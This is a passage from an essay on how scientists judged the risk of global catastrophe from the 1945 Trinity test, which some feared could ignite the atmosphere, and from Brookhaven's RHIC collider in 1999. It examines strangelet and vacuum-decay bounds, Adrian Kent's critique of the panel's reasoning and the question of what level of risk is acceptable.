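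If Kent is right, the interview is still useful as evidence of what risk Compton would tolerate, but not of how large the danger was. Kent infers that Compton thought a real three in a million chance of global catastrophe was about the most that the Allied effort to build the bomb could justify. Even this is uncertain, because Compton named the threshold fourteen years later, when nothing had gone wrong, and may never have applied it. His account is also a little suspect because the calculated risk fell just under the limit.

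In another famous remark from the article, Compton told Buck that it would be "[b]etter to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out accepting any chance, even three in a million.

### The reasons for going ahead

The best reason for testing the bomb was that the physicists had concluded it could not ignite the air. If they were right and had good enough grounds for their conclusion, they needed no other justification as far as ignition was concerned. The other reasons usually given, the fear of a Nazi bomb and the deaths the war was causing, matter only to someone who thinks a real chance of disaster remained. People who defend Trinity by pointing to the war are therefore conceding that there was such a chance, which Bethe never conceded.

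In 1942 the German threat was a serious argument for going ahead. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, and the Allies did not know how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb. Delay might have given Hitler a monopoly on the weapon. The argument weakened as Germany collapsed, and Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he learned that there was no German bomb to race against. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* counts him, along with Isidor Rabi, Leo Szilard and Robert Wilson, among those who saw past a "false urgency". The German threat had mattered greatly to Szilard, who had been ready to drop the bomb on Germany because he thought a Nazi victory would be worse, according to a *Spectator* review of Compton's memoir (Hillaby, 1956).

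*Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, places the reader in April 1945. Germany is nearly beaten, Japan will eventually lose with or without the bomb, and a colleague says the test might ignite the atmosphere. The reader must decide whether to tell Truman to stop it. The scenario leaves out that the real physicists had studied the problem for years, but it isolates the right question, which is what the test could still achieve by then.

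Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, gives three reasons that remained in July.

The first was the war with Japan. The laboratory had two designs. One fired a piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel, and the scientists were confident enough in it to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. But enriching uranium was so slow that they could not have produced many of these bombs. The other design used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. It would give the United States a steady supply of bombs, but it was much more complicated, and most of the laboratory's leaders thought they had to test it.

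Second, they did not want the first trial to be over Japan. If the bomb failed there, they would lose the advantage of surprise, and the enemy might be able to recover a large amount of plutonium.

The third reason was diplomatic. Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and officials wanted him to know beforehand whether the United States had a working weapon. This mostly explains the hurry, but it is a poor reason for accepting any chance of extinction.

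On expected deaths alone, the argument from Japan looks overwhelming, even at Compton's threshold of three in a million, which implies 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people in six years, or over 20,000 a day on average, so 6,900 deaths is about a third of a day of war. The daily toll had presumably fallen by July 1945, with Europe at peace, but on this measure the risk might still have been worth taking if the test brought the end of the war forward by a few days.

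I don't think the sum settles much. It leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and it assumes that the bombs shortened the war, which people disputed at the time and still do. According to Hillaby, Compton thought that the Emperor would have surrendered if he could, but that fanatics would have fought on. The physicist Patrick Blackett disagreed. We also have to subtract the people the bombs killed, at least 150,000 in the two cities by Nautilus' count.

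Another difficulty in crediting the test with shortening the war is that the Hiroshima bomb did not need one. Cancelling Trinity would therefore only have delayed any risk of igniting the atmosphere by three weeks, until Hiroshima, because the air over Japan contains the same nitrogen. To avoid the risk altogether, the Allies would have had to give up using either bomb. The danger of ignition was never really a reason to cancel the test and continue the rest of the programme, and if anything, a test in the desert was the better way to find out whether a bomb would ignite the air.

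A more modest request would have been to delay the test by a month. That might have been long enough for a few good physicists from outside the project to check the argument for mistakes, though not to make the missing measurements of nitrogen fusion, which needed an accelerator that did not exist until the 1950s. The drawbacks would have been a month without the plutonium bomb and Truman knowing less at Potsdam.

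### Secrecy and consent

Nobody outside the project seems to have checked the calculation before the test. The people who did it were very able, and their own lives depended on getting it right. Teller, who raised the concern, also helped to resolve it. But they had spent years on the bomb, wanted it to succeed, and worked for an organisation whose purpose was to finish it. This doesn't make their physics wrong, but everyone in a position to stop the test had reasons to hope it would be judged safe.

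Wartime secrecy prevented the project from publishing its calculations, but it could have shown them to a few trusted outsiders. What happened in 1946 suggests that this would have been useful. When Percy Bridgman questioned the safety of the planned tests at sea, officials passed his letter to Groves, and Restricted Data raises the possibility that it prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their fuller analysis. Wellerstein says that he doesn't know whether it did, but the dates roughly fit. Bridgman also feared that people might turn against science altogether if scientists seemed careless and the public later learned that their case for safety was flimsy.

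Radioactive fallout better shows how the project treated the public, because this danger was real and the planners knew about it. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2024), two Los Alamos scientists warned before the test of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation. Carr reports that about three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose, even under extreme assumptions.

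Groves agreed to radiation monitoring and an evacuation plan, mainly to avoid legal trouble, but he put secrecy first. The army had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to move people out, and two press releases that blamed the blast on an exploding ammunition dump. The second, for use in an evacuation, added that the dump had contained gas shells. The builders of the test site did not know what it was for.

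The dust contaminated more than 1,100 square miles. The planners had overlooked some of the people living nearby, including a couple and their grandson at a ranch near what the scientists came to call Hot Canyon. Medical staff from Los Alamos later quietly checked on the family. According to the National Security Archive, researchers at the National Cancer Institute have since estimated that fallout may account for almost 10% of the thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945.

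The fallout does not show that anyone was careless about igniting the atmosphere, a risk that different people had assessed and reached a different conclusion about. But the project did not warn ranchers a few miles away about fallout, which its own scientists called a definite danger, so it was never going to consult the world's 2.3 billion people about ignition, which its scientists called impossible.

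The realistic way for the Manhattan Project to consult outsiders was to tell elected leaders who could answer for at least some of the people exposed to the risk. A worldwide vote was impossible, and the project could not ask the public about a secret. Groves and Oppenheimer could have briefed Truman in ten minutes on whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If they thought the idea too far-fetched to mention, their silence still left the judgement with the people who had built the bomb.

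### Toby Ord's criticism and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord gives Trinity a prominent place in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future. The title is his name for the period in which we have the power to destroy ourselves but not the wisdom to avoid it. Ord dates the start of this period to 16 July 1945 (Raines, 2020, *How to avoid extinction*). He calls the physicists' position "a new kind of dilemma for modern science" (quoted in The Irish Times).

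Bayesian Investor's 2020 blog review of *The Precipice* lists Trinity among Ord's examples of experts being careless about tiny risks of catastrophe. In the comments, the reviewer explains that the main worry is that the physicists' model might have been wrong. In another estimate about fusion, the same group had concluded that lithium-7, the common form of lithium, would not ignite in a bomb. In March 1954, the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the expected force, apparently because lithium-7 had reacted after all. By this argument, the group could also have been wrong about nitrogen.

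This example is mistaken in an important respect. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports a new analysis of Bravo, using modern computer codes at Los Alamos, which found that reactions in lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. Because this contradicted the standard account, which appears even in the laboratory's own documents, Bates and Chadwick asked colleagues at Livermore for an independent check, which gave similar results.

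Ord's general point still holds, however. Physicists did misjudge lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick report that the accepted size of the reaction that turns it into tritium, a fusion fuel, grew more than sixfold between March and July 1954. The yield of 15 megatons was also about double the prediction, and seventy years later nobody can explain why, which is a reason to be wary of trusting models. Bates and Chadwick can only guess that the calculations had some other flaw, perhaps in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure.

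The size of the mistake matters too. One of the reviewer's readers recalled a declassified 1943 study of atmospheric ignition that found a safety margin of about ten million, though he had seen it many years before and may have been thinking of the 1946 report. He asked how an error like the one at Bravo could overcome a margin like that. An error of a factor of two would exceed the 1946 safety factor of 1.6, but only if something had first heated the air to 100 billion degrees. A factor of two makes no difference if the bomb is a hundred million times too weak to do that. For ignition to happen, the physicists would have had to overlook a whole process, not just get a number wrong.

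Nautilus rejects the charge of carelessness altogether, saying the scientists seem to have checked the danger carefully. I think Ord is too hard on the physics but about right on the procedure. Bethe, Teller and Konopinski took the fear seriously, worked on it early, and made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, at least in the version we can read. But they did not get anyone independent to try to prove them wrong, and the project's leaders never said how much certainty they required.

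### A risk accepted or a fear dismissed

Two accounts of the Trinity test set very different precedents. In one, the scientists knew that they might destroy the world and went ahead. The Irish Times says that the test took place "[d]espite being aware of the existential risk", and Central New Mexico Community College's *Testing the Bomb*, a history textbook, says that the physicists "were not sure" whether the air would burn. In the other, somebody raised an alarming idea, and experts investigated it and found that it was wrong. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, says that Teller's theory was disproved on the blackboard at Los Alamos, and notes that Teller himself signed the 1946 report.

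Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a risk. A reader of a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety argued that we can never be completely certain about the physical world, so there is always some chance that the impossible will happen. In that sense the scientists did accept a risk, but every action carries that kind of risk, even striking a match. According to Restricted Data, the project's own secret history similarly said that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, but that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the earth remained because matter can in theory turn into energy. Trinity is a precedent for knowingly gambling with the world only if the people in charge thought the chance of catastrophe was large enough to weigh against what they hoped to gain.

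Bethe clearly did not think the test carried a chance of catastrophe, and if his recollection is right, neither did Fermi. Teller's view falls somewhere in between, since he wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test but did not say that they had been large. Compton may have weighed a chance of catastrophe against the war and decided that it was just small enough to accept, if he meant what Buck printed. But the only evidence for this is a 1959 magazine interview, and if Bethe is right, Compton had not read the calculations showing that there was no such chance.

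I therefore think "investigated and dismissed" is by far the better description of what the theorists did. It fits Groves less well, although he had the authority to stop the test. He was an engineer and could not have checked the nuclear physics himself, so he had to rely on the scientists building his bomb to tell him that the atmosphere was safe.

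## The 1999 safety review of the Brookhaven collider

Readers of a popular science magazine raised the worry about the Brookhaven collider, and the laboratory answered it in public, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had dealt with their fear of a catastrophe in secret.

Brookhaven, on Long Island, New York, had built its collider, RHIC, to make a quark-gluon plasma. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and gluons hold them together. In the plasma, which forms at very high temperatures, both move almost freely. According to Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000), physicists think all matter was in this state for the first microseconds after the Big Bang. To recreate it, RHIC would smash together gold nuclei moving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, about 200 billion times in ten years.

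Nuclear physicists had faced a similar fear before. Kapusta recalls in *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators* that an internal committee at Berkeley considered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator created in 1974, might make an abnormally dense kind of nuclear matter that would destroy the Earth. The committee thought the possibility remote and said the experiments should proceed.

### The letters and the panel

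In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed two letters about RHIC. *An Overview of Potential Dangers Arising From High Energy Experiments* summarises them. Walter Wagner, who later sued to stop the colliders, asked whether RHIC might create a miniature black hole. Michael Cogill worried more generally that physicists might alter "the underlying nature of things" and be unable to restore it.

The magazine also printed a reply by Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He dismissed the black hole but brought up strangelets himself, comparing them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that questions about RHIC's safety still spread through the media. On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* ran a story headlined "Big Bang machine could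 destroy Earth", and McSweeney's reports that the paper also published an editorial against the collider.

By the end of the month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed four physicists to review the danger: Wilczek; Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT; and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Jaffe, the chairman, had been publishing on strange matter since 1984. Few people knew the subject better, but Wilczek had already published his conclusion about the danger.

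Marburger asked his panel to gather the arguments about safety into one report. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) notes that analysts of large disasters often use two teams, one to make the case for safety and another to look for flaws in it. Marburger's panel had the job of making the case, and Kent took it on himself to look for flaws only after the panel had reported.

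The four men finished their review by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven celebrated the commissioning of the collider on 4 October. Two days later, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced that the report was online and quoted Jaffe as seeing "no reason to delay RHIC operation". The experiments began in 2000.

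### Black holes and the vacuum

The panel's report has more than one version, and they differ in important ways. The physics below comes from the 2000 revision, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues.

The review first addresses a common misunderstanding about energy. Creating anything exotic requires concentrating energy in a tiny space, so a high total is not enough. A gold collision at RHIC would have more total energy than a collision at any earlier accelerator, but far less than a bat hitting a fastball. Other machines had already collided individual particles at higher energies than the quarks and gluons would have at RHIC. RHIC was new in that hundreds of quarks would collide at once.

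A mass *M* becomes a black hole if something squeezes it into a small enough radius *R*. Physicists can measure how close it is with the ratio

2*GM* / *Rc*²,

where *G* is the strength of gravity and *c* the speed of light. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy of a collision ended up in a region about a hundredth the width of a proton, and gave the ratio as 10⁻²². (Their own mass and radius actually give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the printed figure appears to be a slip, though it overstates the danger.) The calculation assumes that gravity obeys its ordinary laws at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that no accelerator of the time could make a black hole, and the question came back with the Large Hadron Collider.

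Vacuum decay would be worse than a black hole. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might tip space into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees had studied this in 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal. They used the cosmic-ray argument, in which nature's own collisions supply the clean record. Cosmic rays are fast nuclei and other particles that fly through space, and now and then two of them collide. Hut and Rees counted the collisions that had happened near enough, and long enough ago, for vacuum decay to have reached us by now. With the panel's updated data, the number comparable to RHIC's is about 10⁴⁷ for iron nuclei, which gives a risk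 bound of

2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. A collision needs two of them, so counting only collisions between nuclei this heavy weakens the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still extremely small. However, the argument is weakened by the fact that nobody could be alive to notice vacuum decay, so people would find no sign of it in their past however common it was.

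### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

The panel took strangelets more seriously. These are hypothetical lumps of three kinds of quark, called up, down and strange. Ordinary matter contains just the first two, because strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into the lighter kinds. But two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so when many quarks are packed together, some have to take high-energy states. Adding a third kind makes more low-energy states available. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that because of this effect, a lump containing all three kinds might be more stable than an ordinary nucleus.

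A disaster at RHIC would require four things to be true.

- **Strange matter is stable in bulk.** It would have to hold together without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Searches have found none, and rough calculations suggest that the forces between the quarks tend to make it fall apart. Jaffe and colleagues thought stability unlikely but not impossible.
- **Very small lumps last long enough to do harm.** A strangelet would need about a ten-millionth of a second to slow down and stop in the surrounding material. Collisions could make only small strangelets, and surface effects make small lumps less stable than large ones, as they do with nuclei.
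- **The most stable kind has a negative charge.** Because strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them than of the others, which would make it positive. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and behave like the nucleus of an odd atom, repelling other nuclei. (Kent found an exception. Inside the Sun gravity would overcome the repulsion, so nobody should put contaminated detector parts on a spacecraft going there.)
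- **RHIC can make one.** Strangelets are cold and dense and gold collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace.

If all four were true, the strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and become positively charged. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth. In a 1999 CERN paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the Earth might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

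The panel made a rough calculation of how often RHIC might produce a negative strangelet. They took one with the mass of 20 protons or neutrons and a charge of −1, which would need 22 strange quarks among its 60. In earlier experiments, adding one more proton or neutron to a clump had made it about 50 times rarer. Physicists estimated that each strange quark made it another five times rarer. Collisions readily produce clumps of two, so the strangelet needs 18 more particles as well as the 22 strange quarks:

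(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

Over RHIC's ten years, that comes to 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This estimate comes from a model and assumes that such a strangelet can exist. Almost every model also predicts that collisions produce fewer strangelets as their energy rises, so RHIC should be safer than earlier accelerators.

One proposed mechanism, "strangeness distillation", might have made RHIC more likely to produce strangelets. In this process, a quark-gluon plasma cools by evaporating particles from its surface, and strange quarks collect in what remains. But data from CERN suggested that the hot matter expands rapidly instead of slowly evaporating.

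Jaffe and colleagues argued that the collider could cause a catastrophe only if several independent arguments were all wrong. The arguments are not completely independent, because those about stability and charge use simplified models of the same forces between quarks. The argument about production seems more independent because it relies on temperature and on what earlier collisions produced.

### Counting collisions on the Moon

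Accelerators had been colliding heavy nuclei for years without harm. Dar and colleagues point out that RHIC would take a century to match the number of lead collisions in one CERN experiment. Anyone worried about RHIC therefore had to suppose that dangerous strangelets formed only at higher energies, or that RHIC's head-on beams posed a risk that the older experiments, which fired a beam at a stationary target, did not.

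The panel found a much longer record of collisions on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays and has iron in its surface. Iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS). The Moon has undergone about 10²⁸ of these collisions over 5 billion years without turning into strange matter.

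When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates usually keeps moving forward at high speed and may break up against other nuclei in the soil. At RHIC the two beams have equal and opposite motion, so a new particle could be almost at rest and survive. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this difference by counting only one lunar collision in a million. Counting all 10²⁸ would have given a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. The allowance was cautious if, as they expected, strangelets mostly form close to the speed of one of the original nuclei.

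The bound then depends on which lunar collisions resemble those at RHIC. In the table, "gold" includes all very heavy nuclei.

| Lunar collisions that count | Number in 5 billion years | Number after the allowance | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy or above | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy or above | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy or above | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
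| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy or above | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

The bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion, assumes that iron nuclei produce strangelets as readily as gold nuclei do, and that low-energy collisions produce them at least as readily as high-energy ones. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the bound weakens by a factor of 500,000, to 1 in 100,000. If one of the colliding nuclei must also be as heavy as gold, the Moon's survival provides no bound.

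Jaffe and colleagues had good reasons to prefer the smallest figure. Theory suggests that lower energies favour strangelets, and it gives no reason to think that gold can make them but iron cannot. But these reasons are theoretical, and the Moon argument was attractive because it seemed to depend on observation alone. The panel admitted that the bound disappears if strangelets form only at rest in the centre of a collision, and called that assumption "bizarre". Kent replied that the bound would fail even without that assumption if iron simply produced far fewer strangelets than gold.

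### The evidence from exploding stars

Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions more like RHIC's. Occasionally, two heavy cosmic-ray nuclei with nearly equal energy collide head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision could be moving slowly enough to survive. It would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star, then convert that star into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova.

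Their calculation starts with *p*, the chance that a single gold collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. They counted only collisions between very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. Over 10 billion years, these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so its chance of containing a strangelet would be about 10¹⁶ × *p*.

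A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and at most about five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. Since no such increase has been seen, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, the bound that Kent converted into 120 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues also considered a strangelet that consumed the Earth over billions of years, which weakened the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁶ on their most pessimistic assumptions.

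This argument avoids the problem with vacuum decay because people would survive the explosions of distant stars and could count them. Jaffe and colleagues thought the argument was too cautious, and that including iron and lower energies would lower the bound to about 10⁻²¹.

The argument from the survival of stars has a different gap. A strangelet in space has to last for millions of years before it ends up in a star, while one at RHIC would have to last only a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest and start growing. If strangelets last long enough to grow at RHIC but decay before they can reach a star, RHIC could be dangerous even though the stars are unharmed. Kent added that slow strangelets might break up more easily than nuclei do, or might react harmlessly with the hydrogen that fills space but not with heavier elements on Earth.

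The Moon helps here, because a strangelet that stopped in lunar soil would have had as much time to grow as one on Earth. Each record therefore covers some of the cases the other misses. Both would miss strangelets only if they decayed too soon to reach a star and also formed only in gold collisions or only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues thought this extremely contrived, but accepted that it left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

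### "A comfortable margin of error"

The panel was much more confident about these bounds in the version that Brookhaven put online in October 1999, even though they were ten times weaker there. That version gave 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ where the revised table has 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The panel wrote that the two weakest bounds still left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them allowed up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

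Kent doubted that any sane person would offer such a figure to reassure the public, and suspected that the panel had become confused. In a note added in 2015, he guessed how. Under the assumptions behind the 10⁻⁴ figure, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving that is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Since the Moon is still there, RHIC looks safe by a huge margin.

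The Moon's survival rules out only a high chance of disaster, because if the chance were smaller, fewer strangelets would be expected on the Moon and its chance of survival would rise very quickly.

| Chance of disaster at RHIC | Expected dangerous strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 10,000 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
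| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |

On these assumptions, the Moon's survival is strong evidence against a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but the Moon could easily have survived a 1 in 10,000 chance. The 1 in 10,000 figure included no margin, and 95% confidence would have required tripling it to about 1 in 3,300.

Dar and colleagues made the same mistake when they wrote that their result made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At their bound, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over that time is one, so the bound allows a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed. The first version of the panel's review had similarly described the supernova bound as 100 million times below what safety required, but a risk 100 million times higher would have made disaster likely within five years.

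None of this makes the collider more dangerous, and the true chance of catastrophe may well have been zero. But eminent physicists made the mistake twice, in documents meant to reassure the public, and it did not involve a subtle point of nuclear theory.

### The revised report

After Kent's criticisms, the panel rewrote the report. They removed the reassuring descriptions of the bounds and recognised that strangelets might decay before reaching a star. They also stated that they did not attempt to decide what risk would be acceptable, which became a separate dispute. They thanked Kent in the text for corresponding with them about risk.

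The revision subtly changed the review's main conclusion. The original conclusion, quoted in Physics Today in January 2000, was that the disasters were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The revision excludes them on the basis of "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" and uses observations as additional support where data exist.

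Jaffe and colleagues insisted that the theoretical arguments were enough on their own. They said that the bounds from the Moon and the stars had never been central, and that no bound is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They also pointed out, correctly, that finding a loophole in a bound does not make a strangelet any more likely. Showing that evidence from the Moon doesn't apply to gold collisions gives no reason to think those collisions are dangerous.

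Dar and colleagues agreed with the review that RHIC was safe, but they did not believe that theory alone could show it. They wrote that nobody could settle theoretically, with the tools available, whether RHIC might make a strangelet, so they relied on evidence from stars instead. In a 1999 commentary in *Nature* that Kent quotes, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson said that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of such a disaster.

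The theoretical case still looks strong, especially the argument that hot collisions are a very poor way to make cold lumps of strange matter. Data from earlier accelerators supported it, and the margins were enormous. Kent himself said that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing, and that relying on them alone might be defensible, but he complained that the public had heard a different case. When Brookhaven announced the report in October 1999, Marburger reassured the public by saying that nature had been producing such collisions for billions of years without disaster.

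As Kent understood it, the US government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought authorisation again after the revision or tried to publicise the changes. In April 2003, nearly three years after the revised text came out, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the version with the comfortable margin of error.

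## The dispute over what risk would have been acceptable at Brookhaven

In the revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they would not try to decide how high a chance of catastrophe was acceptable. But the collider was about to run, so somebody had to decide, at least implicitly. In a paper first circulated in September 2000 and published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004, Kent complained that nobody seemed ever to have examined the question seriously. He set aside the theoretical case for safety and asked only whether the bounds from the Moon and exploding stars were reassuring enough on their own, as both groups of physicists had originally suggested they were.

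### The argument from 120 deaths

Kent applied his worst-case test to the main risk bound derived from exploding stars, 2 × 10⁻⁸. His argument has four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. We should treat the bound as if it were the true chance. This assumes that we have no other evidence of safety, or have agreed to leave it out.
2. Running the collider for ten years would then mean 120 expected deaths. This counts only people alive at the time.
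3. Such a gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. This assumes that society should be averse to gambling with many lives.
4. No government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. This is a guess about politics. Kent supposes that most people would draw the line somewhere below about ten deaths.

If all four are right, a bound of 1 in 50 million could not justify running the collider without help from theory.

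The fourth step is plausible, but it can't be a general rule that no project may kill 120 people, since governments build motorways knowing that people will die on them. Drivers at least use the road, whereas most of the people a strangelet would kill had little to gain from a collider on Long Island. A more serious difficulty is that certainty may matter in itself. A director who runs a machine knowing that it will kill 120 people comes close to killing them deliberately, and one who takes a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone does not. Someone could therefore consistently refuse the certain deaths and accept the small risk, but they would have to reject the third step.

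Kent also proposed that a risk should be called negligible only if the expected deaths are well below one. With 6 billion people, the probability of killing everyone then has to be well below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Most of the published bounds were far above that.

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Source of the bound | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Moon, most favourable assumptions | 0.12 |
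| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Exploding stars, main result | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Moon, counting only very heavy cosmic rays | 12,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Moon, counting only collisions at RHIC's energy | 60,000 |

Even the smallest of these is equivalent to about a 1 in 8 chance of killing one person.

### Stricter thresholds

Kent then looked for a limit that a public body had already adopted for another danger, and chose the British rules for burying solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep the chance of serious harm to health below 1 in 100,000 a year, and to go on looking for improvements until it fell below 1 in a million. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five as a representative number and scaled the limit down to a disaster that kills everyone:

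10⁻⁶ × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

This assumes that a collider should meet the same standard as a waste dump, and that the tolerable probability falls at least as fast as the death toll rises. It also treats the British rule as a limit on the chance of killing a group, which is debatable. As Kent describes them, the figures apply to the people most at risk because of where they live or what they do, usually a few to a few hundred people. If the rule was meant to limit each person's risk, RHIC passes easily. The main bound from exploding stars gives each person on Earth at most a 1 in 500 million chance of death per year, 500 times below the stricter British figure.

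The threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore comes almost entirely from counting how many people are exposed. There is a good case for counting them, because regulators did not write the rules for waste dumps to cover risks to the whole world. The Environmental Law Institute similarly compares the Brookhaven bound with American clean-up goals for toxic waste sites and notes that a collider would endanger vastly more people. But Kent, not the Board, made the adjustment for the number of people, so the British rules do not themselves require 10⁻¹⁵.

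His second threshold includes people who have not been born. He supposed that humanity had a reasonable chance of surviving for the billion years or so that the Earth has left, with about 10 billion people alive at a time and each living 100 years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years / 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is ten million times the number of people alive at once, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² per year. If humanity would otherwise last only another million years, the same method gives 10⁻¹⁹.

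The hardest assumption to defend is that it is a loss when people never come to exist. Kent supports it by pointing out that the British board wanted future generations to have at least as much protection as people living now. But a rule against poisoning our descendants applies only if there are descendants, so it can't be used to judge how bad it would be to have none. Kent admits that it is unclear who would bear the loss. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone, if the planet stayed fit for life in the second case. People who see little difference have no reason to accept 10⁻²² as the limit on acceptable risk.

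None of the bounds in the table meets either threshold. The smallest, 2 × 10⁻¹² per year, is 2,000 times the first threshold. The Brookhaven panel's theoretical estimate of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for the whole ten years would meet both, but it came from a model, not from observation.

### Multiplying by the world's population

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and helped derive the bound from exploding stars, told *New Scientist* in October 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people on Earth. Kent quotes the remark as a warning against trusting laboratories' scientists on questions of risk.

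The size of the population at risk matters, because a 1 in 50 million chance of killing one technician is better than the same chance of killing everybody. De Rújula was wrong if he meant to deny this. He may have meant only that the figure of 120 is not a forecast of how many people will die, which is true and which Kent accepts.

A better objection starts from a distinction that the physicist Francesco Calogero makes in *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (2001), between the chance that dangerous strangelets can exist and the chance that a given experiment makes one. If we fully understood nature, the first probability would be either zero or one, but the second would remain a matter of chance because quantum physics is random. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, Kapusta (2008) contrasts this with a lottery, which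 somebody is bound to win eventually, whereas RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it ran.

The figure of 120 deaths partly reflects ignorance about which laws of nature are true. A laboratory director shares that ignorance, just as someone who hands a child a snake may not know whether it is poisonous. Averaging over possible laws may seem odd when only one set is true, but that objection does not show that the director may ignore the number of people exposed.

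### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

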